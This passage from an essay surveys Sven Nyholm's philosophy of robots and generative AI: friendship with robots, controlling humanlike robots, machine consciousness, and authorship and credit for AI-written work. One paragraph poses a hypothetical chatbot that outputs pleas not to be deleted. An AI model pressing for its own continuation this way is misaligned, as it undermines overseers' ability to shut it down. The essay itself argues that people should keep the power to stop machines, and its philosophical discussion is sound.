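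Danaher disagrees. In *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), he applies his theory to these relationships and suggests that they can be morally significant if the robots behave in the right ways. But he thinks a robot might have to do far more to count as a friend than to deserve basic moral consideration.

Nyholm's case is stronger here than on moral status. Suppose a man learns from a letter that his wife has pretended to love him for twenty years. The letter hurts him because she didn't love him, even though she treated him perfectly. Danaher could reply that the man still relied on behaviour, because writing a letter is something she did. Danaher may be right about how people find out whether someone loves them, but they want the love itself as well as evidence of it.

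However, this argument relies on present robots' lack of emotions, so it doesn't rule out friendship with later ones. People might also accept a lesser form of friendship. In *Machines as Colleagues, Friends and Lovers*, Danaher and Nyholm's reading list for episode 8 includes Helen Ryland's view that friendship between humans and robots comes in degrees. Nyholm could accept a weak degree of friendship without giving up his main point. He and Smids have already argued that a robot could more easily be a good colleague than a good friend or lover, because we care less about our colleagues' inner lives.

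### Controlling a robot that looks human

In January 2023 Bouke van Balen interviewed Nyholm for the podcast of ESDiT, a research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. According to the notes to the episode, *Sven Nyholm on "A new control problem?"* (2023), a recent paper of his was the "backbone" of the discussion. The argument below comes from that paper, and he may have put it differently on air.

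Nyholm thinks that whether control is good depends on who controls what, whereas most discussions of controlling AI assume that control is good and that the danger lies in losing it. We admire a violinist's control over her violin, and many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue. But it is wrong for one adult to have complete control over another, even if no further harm comes of it. When an AI system works as an extension of its user's agency, controlling it is a kind of self-control and may be good in itself. Humanlike robots are a harder case. Nyholm doesn't think such a robot is a person, but it represents one, so complete control over it represents something deeply wrong.

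Nyholm's example is the robot that Elon Musk announced in August 2021. Musk promised that people would be able to overpower or run away from it. Those are sensible precautions, and the robot had no face or personality, so it was easy to see as a tool. Nyholm asks us to imagine the same plans for a robot like Erica, which the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a real woman. Giving up control of such a robot might be dangerous, but keeping control would symbolise owning a person. He therefore advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason. He thinks there may be a strong reason for Kaspar, a robot used in therapy for autistic children, but not for Musk's robot. He adds that anyone who controls a humanlike robot should make it clear that treating a human that way would be wrong.

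The argument proves less than it seems to, because looking human isn't enough to make control objectionable, even as a symbol. A puppeteer has complete control over a puppet that looks human, and nobody minds. Parents control small children, which Nyholm himself says can be good. His worry is more convincing about particular designs, such as a robot servant that looks like a young woman and never refuses an order. If such a robot could suffer, its suffering would be a bigger problem than what its treatment symbolised.

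### "Debatably conscious" machines

In the November 2026 interview with Miller, Nyholm borrows Schwitzgebel's phrase "debatably conscious" for beings whose consciousness experts dispute. He fears that AI systems will soon count as conscious according to some respectable theories but not others. For example, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. On that view, a chatbot is unlikely to be conscious, however well it talks. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a matter of processing information in the right way could reach the opposite conclusion about the same chatbot.

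Miller asks whether world models, which are a system's internal representations of its surroundings, matter for consciousness. Nyholm answers that they may be necessary, but he thinks a conscious system also needs a body or hardware with sensors, interacting with an environment that it experiences. He recalls Musk describing self-driving cars as "semi-conscious robots on wheels" and asks whether a car's body, sensors and reactions are enough, but leaves the question open. His condition can't answer it, because requiring the car to experience its environment comes close to requiring that it be conscious.

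Nyholm doesn't think consciousness is yet the best explanation when chatbots talk as though they had feelings. People write a lot about their experiences, and chatbots reproduce patterns in that writing. With the right prompt, a chatbot is likely to produce text that sounds like the work of a conscious being.

This improves on his objection to Danaher because it gives a rival explanation of the behaviour. At Tilburg, Nathan Wildman imagined a chatbot that generated text at random and happened to hold one intelligible conversation. Danaher replied that one conversation wasn't enough, and that if the chatbot kept talking sensibly, learning about the randomness shouldn't change our minds. Real chatbots do keep talking sensibly, and their training explains why, which luck could not. Danaher might answer that children also learn to say "it hurts" from other people, but babies cry before they can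 talk, so some of our evidence of their pain doesn't come from copied words.

The training explanation takes away a reason for thinking that chatbots are conscious, but it doesn't show that they aren't. Nyholm seems to recognise this, since he doubts that AI will be conscious any time soon but also says that we can't yet explain consciousness in humans and animals.

He thinks all this makes AI hard to regulate. People respond to the systems in very different ways, and nobody quite knows how to interpret them. Today's chatbots are also too new for anyone to have studied their effects over ten years. Experts disagree about what the systems can do, including how intelligent they are. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two computer scientists argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus and others replied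 that the four had changed the definition.

Suppose a parliament has to decide whether a company may delete a chatbot that outputs pleas not to be deleted. On some theories the chatbot may have interests, and on others deleting it matters no more morally than deleting a spreadsheet. Parliament would have to take a side or hedge, and Nyholm expects the scientific controversy to last "quite a long time".

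Lawmakers and companies don't always wait for scientists to agree. Britain's animal sentience law of 2022 covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters, although researchers still argue about what these animals feel. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models, even as the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots. If Nagel is right, such safeguards probably do little harm. A right not to be switched off would do far more harm, and it would conflict with Nyholm's demand that people be able to stop the machines they build.

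### What has changed since 2020

Christoph Durt, a philosopher at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies, reviewed *Humans and Robots* in 2022. He found it clear, sober and balanced, but complained that its definitions of robots and humans were vague and that it ignored borderline cases such as certain chatbots. The second complaint proved relevant, because hosts soon wanted to talk about chatbots. In July 2022, after a Google engineer had come to believe that an AI was conscious, the Swiss broadcaster SRF included an interview of about twenty minutes with Nyholm in a programme on machine consciousness. The last twelve minutes or so of his May 2023 interview on Parker's Pensées were about whether anyone should try to make conscious AI, according to the timed notes at ivy.fm. In July 2026, according to MCML, Nyholm was still discussing the ethics of welcoming robots into people's homes.

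Durt also thought that the book said too little about how human psychology distorts our view of robots. The book lists four troublesome features of the mind: a habit of attributing mental states, a conflict between quick and slow thinking, tribalism and laziness. Only the first gets a chapter, which Durt found convincing. Nyholm's remarks to Miller supply some of this detail for chatbots. He points out that using a chat window is just like texting a friend. You write something, wait a little, and an answer appears as if someone had typed it, which makes it feel as though someone is there.

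His basic view has hardly changed. Durt quotes the book as saying that "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature", and notes that Nyholm doesn't argue against the possibility of robot minds but resists attributing humanlike ones to robots. In 2026, Nyholm is just as reluctant to infer a mind from humanlike behaviour, but he treats the question as more pressing. In the 2022 paper on control, he called robots with humanlike minds a big "if", and not a very realistic one. He still doubts that conscious AI is near, but he now expects that some respectable theories will soon imply that he is wrong.

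## Generative AI, authorship and who deserves credit

### Degrees of authorship

Nyholm told Miller in November 2026 that the thesis of his short book on AI and authorship is that the less a person does and the more the AI does, the weaker the person's claim to be the author of the text. Someone who plans, drafts and revises an article is fully its author, while someone who hands most of that work to a chatbot may only "kind of" be its author.

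Nyholm doesn't think the AI becomes the author instead, so if the human has done very little, the text may have no author at all. He told Miller that this "might be fine". He sounded more concerned in the abstract of his keynote *Generative AI's Gappiness* (Nyholm, 2023), where he listed authorship among several gaps that generative AI creates and argued that filling them would take new ideas and norms.

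The thesis is simple partly because it leaves open what counts as doing less. A commenter on *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gives the example of writing a rough twelve-sentence paragraph and having a language model cut it to four. The final wording may be mostly the model's, but the thoughts are the philosopher's. Someone who types "write a paragraph about free will" could get four equally good sentences without having had a thought about free will. The two people have roughly equal claims to authorship if it depends on wording, but the philosopher has a much stronger claim if it depends on ideas. Nyholm lists planning, writing and drafting among the things people outsource, so he presumably counts both ideas and wording, but he doesn't tell Miller how to weigh one against the other.

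### Why the AI is not an author

A few publications list ChatGPT as a co-author. Nyholm objects to this, drawing on a paper by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. A chatbot may send consecutive questions to different data centres, perhaps because a specialised version of the model handles one of them. The user is then dealing with a network of computers, possibly in different cities, though it seems like a single individual. Anyone who wants to credit the AI must either name the whole network as the co-author or accept that there is no distinct individual to name. Nyholm calls this the elusive author problem.

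Being spread across different places doesn't seem to be enough to rule out authorship, though. Forty scientists in six countries can write a report together. And some language models run on a single laptop, but being easy to locate doesn't make them better qualified as authors.

The forty scientists can approve the report and answer for its mistakes. Nyholm, Porsdam Mann, Earp, Danaher and ten others gave this reason in a 2023 paper, *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. The paper goes through the four conditions that medical journal editors recommend for authorship. A language model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and by drafting the manuscript. But it cannot approve the final version in the sense the editors intend, and it cannot be accountable for the work. This reasoning is also closer to Nyholm's account of self-driving cars, which leaves humans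 responsible because the car can't answer for what it does.

Miller brought up David Gunkel and described him as a deconstructionist, meaning that the reader supplies a text's meaning and the author "dies". Nyholm, a friend of Gunkel's, thinks they probably agree that people who write with AI are less than full authors. But he says Gunkel is more pragmatic and sees the result as a new type of product, while Nyholm is "more old school" and likes authors. He finds it ironic that Gunkel keeps producing books. Gunkel could reply that he can write books and still let readers decide what they mean. The disagreement becomes more serious when somebody wants a grade or a promotion for a text, because then it matters who did the work.

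### Why blame is easier to deserve than credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people deserve credit and blame on different conditions, and that this makes a difference when they use AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People deserve credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice to bring it about.
2. People can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were reckless or negligent, even if they didn't intend it.
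3. People who rely heavily on AI often contribute little effort or skill.
4. Using an AI's output without checking it is often negligent.
5. So people who rely heavily on AI often lose the credit for good results but keep the blame for bad ones.

The Meetup abstract for one of Nyholm's talks includes the question of whether students who rely very heavily on AI still deserve the same grade. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War, skims it and hands it in. If the essay is excellent, she doesn't deserve the praise, because she did almost nothing to make it so. The same lack of effort makes her blameworthy if the essay cites a book that doesn't exist, since she could have looked the book up.

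The first two premises also hold outside AI. A driver isn't praised for getting home safely, but he is to blame if he hits someone while texting. AI makes the third premise true far more often, because people can now produce impressive work with hardly any effort. A good essay, for example, is no longer decent evidence that a student worked on it.

The asymmetry shrinks when people are careful. Imagine a radiologist who examines a scan thoroughly, consults an AI system and still misses a tumour that no doctor could have been expected to see. She isn't to blame, and there may be a responsibility gap if nobody else is either. If the system finds a tumour she had overlooked, she deserves some credit for taking the warning seriously, though less than if she had found it herself. Nyholm seems to allow for such cases. He used diagnosis as an example in a May 2025 lecture, and HIDA's *AI, Responsibility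 Gaps, and Asymmetries between Credit and Blame* (2025) says only that praise is "typically" harder to deserve. The patient will hardly care who found the tumour, but authorship matters to the student's professor, who set the essay to find out what the student could do.

In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, Nyholm (2025) adds that people have different motives and incentives for accepting praise and blame. Most people are presumably keener to accept praise than blame, which is a reason to be wary of a user's own estimate of how much the AI did.

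### Credit for prompting and checking

Some users will say they do work hard. A student might spend a week with a chatbot, reject six drafts, supply better examples and check every source. The third premise is false in her case, so the argument gives no reason to deny her credit.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues can accept this. They say a user's claim to intellectual property depends on how much labour or creativity the user puts in, and they are particularly interested in people who adapt a model by giving it examples or training it further. On their account, a work is authorless only when human input falls below some threshold.

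Nyholm's thesis about doing more and doing less would be more useful if he specified which activities matter for which kind of credit. A film director deserves credit for directing, but nobody would also give him the prize for best actor. Similarly, a student who works hard with a chatbot may deserve top marks in a course on using chatbots, but in a writing course she has worked hard at something other than writing. Effort alone is also a poor measure, since a clumsy user might take twice as long to get a worse essay.

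### The article that Claude wrote

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's language model Claude. The listed author was Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student.

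Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?") that the journal article mentions Claude as a method and includes a report on how Goldstein worked with it. The journal's editor, Jason Brennan, explained that Claude isn't named as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow it.

This paragraph applies Nyholm's view to the case and does not report his own verdict. Wiley's rule gives the right result, since Claude isn't an author. But the byline suggests that Goldstein is fully the author, when he is probably only "kind of" the author. He did much less of the writing than an author normally does, but he came up with the thesis and some of the arguments. A byline can't show such distinctions, so readers have to find them in the acknowledgements and the report.

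Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement. They would acknowledge a model that meets some of the conditions for authorship without listing it as an author, and they want authors to submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix. They followed this advice in their own paper, attaching the brainstorming document that ChatGPT had produced before they drafted the paper themselves. They don't ask for disclosure when a model only suggests a title or shortens a few sentences.

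The asymmetry between blame and credit applies here too. If the article misrepresents an opponent, Goldstein is to blame, because he approved it and Claude can't be held responsible. If Claude produced a brilliant argument, Goldstein deserves less credit than if he had thought of it himself. He does deserve credit for the experiment, which took some courage.

But his comparison with a supervisor is awkward for him. A supervisor who published a student's draft under his own name and thanked the student at the end would be taking credit for the student's work. Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, holds that, other things equal, it is acceptable to ask a language model to do something only if it would be acceptable to ask a human to do it. Weinberg (2026) reports in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* that van Oosterum concludes nobody may have a model write an article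 without acknowledging it. Goldstein did acknowledge Claude, but a human who had written that much would expect to be an author. On Nyholm's view, not listing Claude as an author is less of a problem because there is no second author to cheat, though readers may still be misled about how much Goldstein did.

Whether that matters depends on what articles are for. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes Goldstein as saying, "My goal is to discover new, important truths". If truth is the only goal, readers can judge the arguments without knowing who thought of them. But later in August the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explains the decision in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* by saying that journals also identify and credential talented researchers, and that there are few other ways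 to do so. For that purpose, a hiring committee needs to know what Goldstein can do without Claude, or at least what he adds to it.

A ban on AI-authored articles will be hard to enforce if authors don't disclose their use of AI. Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12 per cent of philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. The figure varies with the detection software and with how many false alarms one is willing to accept. It also doesn't distinguish authors who had AI tidy up a paragraph from those who had it write a whole article, and on Nyholm's view that difference matters most.

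People whose work went into an AI's answer may also deserve credit. Svensson mentions a dispute over OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations for fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with ChatGPT's help, alleges that OpenAI's model had stored his unfinished work, where the company's team could see it. Whether or not he is right, a text without an author may still contain someone's ideas, and people should still try to find out whose they are.

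### Friend one minute, tool the next

Goldstein likens Claude to a doctoral student and publishes its work under his own name. Nyholm sees a similar switch in ordinary users, who may treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner and then use it to write an essay they hand in as their own. He told Miller that this seems fairly common to him and that it results partly from how companies design chatbots.

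Miller asked whether people do the same with each other, talking business one moment and family the next. Nyholm agreed that this is natural and gave the example of a small town, where someone may have a drink with their doctor one day and be on the operating table the next. The doctor must then think of the friend as a body to cut open, but a few weeks later the two may be playing tennis again.

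The comparison makes the switch seem less strange, but the surgeon operates for the friend's sake, while the student doesn't use the chatbot for the chatbot's sake. If she really thought of it as a friend, she ought to feel that she was handing in a friend's essay, which would be unfair to the friend as well as dishonest towards the professor. If she thinks of it as a tool, she isn't taking credit from anyone, but then it is odd to confide in it as though it cared. She can avoid the inconsistency by treating the friendship as a kind of make-believe, as many users probably do, but the essay still wouldn't be hers.

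People could also avoid blame by changing their story about who wrote something. A consultant might call a report "my analysis" until a client finds an invented statistic, then say the chatbot made it up. On Nyholm's account, that excuse fails because the consultant should have checked the statistic.

### Convenience, skill and meaning

If people can claim credit for less of what they produce, they may also lose some of the satisfaction of having achieved it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect some skilled workers to supervise language models that do their old work. A translator, for example, might spend her days checking a machine's translations. Readers would get more books, but she would get less credit for a good sentence and still be to blame for a mistake she missed. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the loss an "achievement gap", an idea from Nyholm's earlier work with Danaher. New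 tasks may bring new achievements, as they often have before, but checking someone else's sentences seems a poor substitute for writing your own.

She may also get worse at checking. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that relying too much on language models may harm students' writing and analysis and keep them from learning to think critically. This weakens the reply that users earn credit by checking, since a student who has never learned to build an argument will struggle to spot a bad one. They still suggest that students use models to criticise their essay plans and explain difficult topics, and that teachers use the models' factual errors to show why checking matters.

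Nyholm took up these themes on Digdeep in March 2026, in a podcast whose title raises the question of whether AI will make life better or just more convenient. MCML's *Will AI Make Our Lives Better* (2026) mentions the potential loss of human capabilities and a concern about laziness. Convenience isn't bad in itself. Few people miss washing clothes by hand, and someone who lets a chatbot fill in a tax return has probably lost nothing worth keeping. The worry is more serious when doing the work is part of what makes the result worth having, as with writing a wedding speech for one's sister.

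In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm connects AI with responsibility, authorship and meaning in life. MCML lists Nyholm's October 2026 reply to Mizrahi's review of the book, in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*.

### The AI wager

Nyholm worries most about the bet he described to The Creative Process, that AI will solve many of people's problems, from producing art to doing medical research and planning their lives. He said that "we're gambling, at the extreme end, with the future of humanity". He says only that "we'll see" whether the bet works out.

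The name recalls Blaise Pascal's argument that it is wise to bet on God's existence, because a believer loses little if wrong and gains everything if right. The AI wager is much less comfortable, since both the possible gain and the possible loss are enormous. Whether it is a good bet depends on how likely each outcome is and on whether people can reduce the danger without giving up most of the benefits. Nyholm's remark leaves both questions open, but it is a reason to ask them before relying on AI everywhere, and perhaps to prefer uses that people can still reverse.

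The word "we" also obscures the fact that a few companies place most of the bet, while everyone would share in the worst losses. Nyholm's call for democratic oversight is a natural response to this. According to MCML's *What Is Intelligence* (2025), he argues in a research film for collective reflection and an intentional approach to AI, rather than a future "dictated by inevitability or industry alone".

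Some of the proposals he has co-authored are more modest. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend workshops, community gatherings and online platforms where the public can discuss language models, along with labels on AI-generated text and stricter transparency rules. A government could learn what people want from such forums, but they couldn't make a company change its plans. Legislators or regulators would need the power to set conditions on the most dangerous systems and to halt them if necessary.
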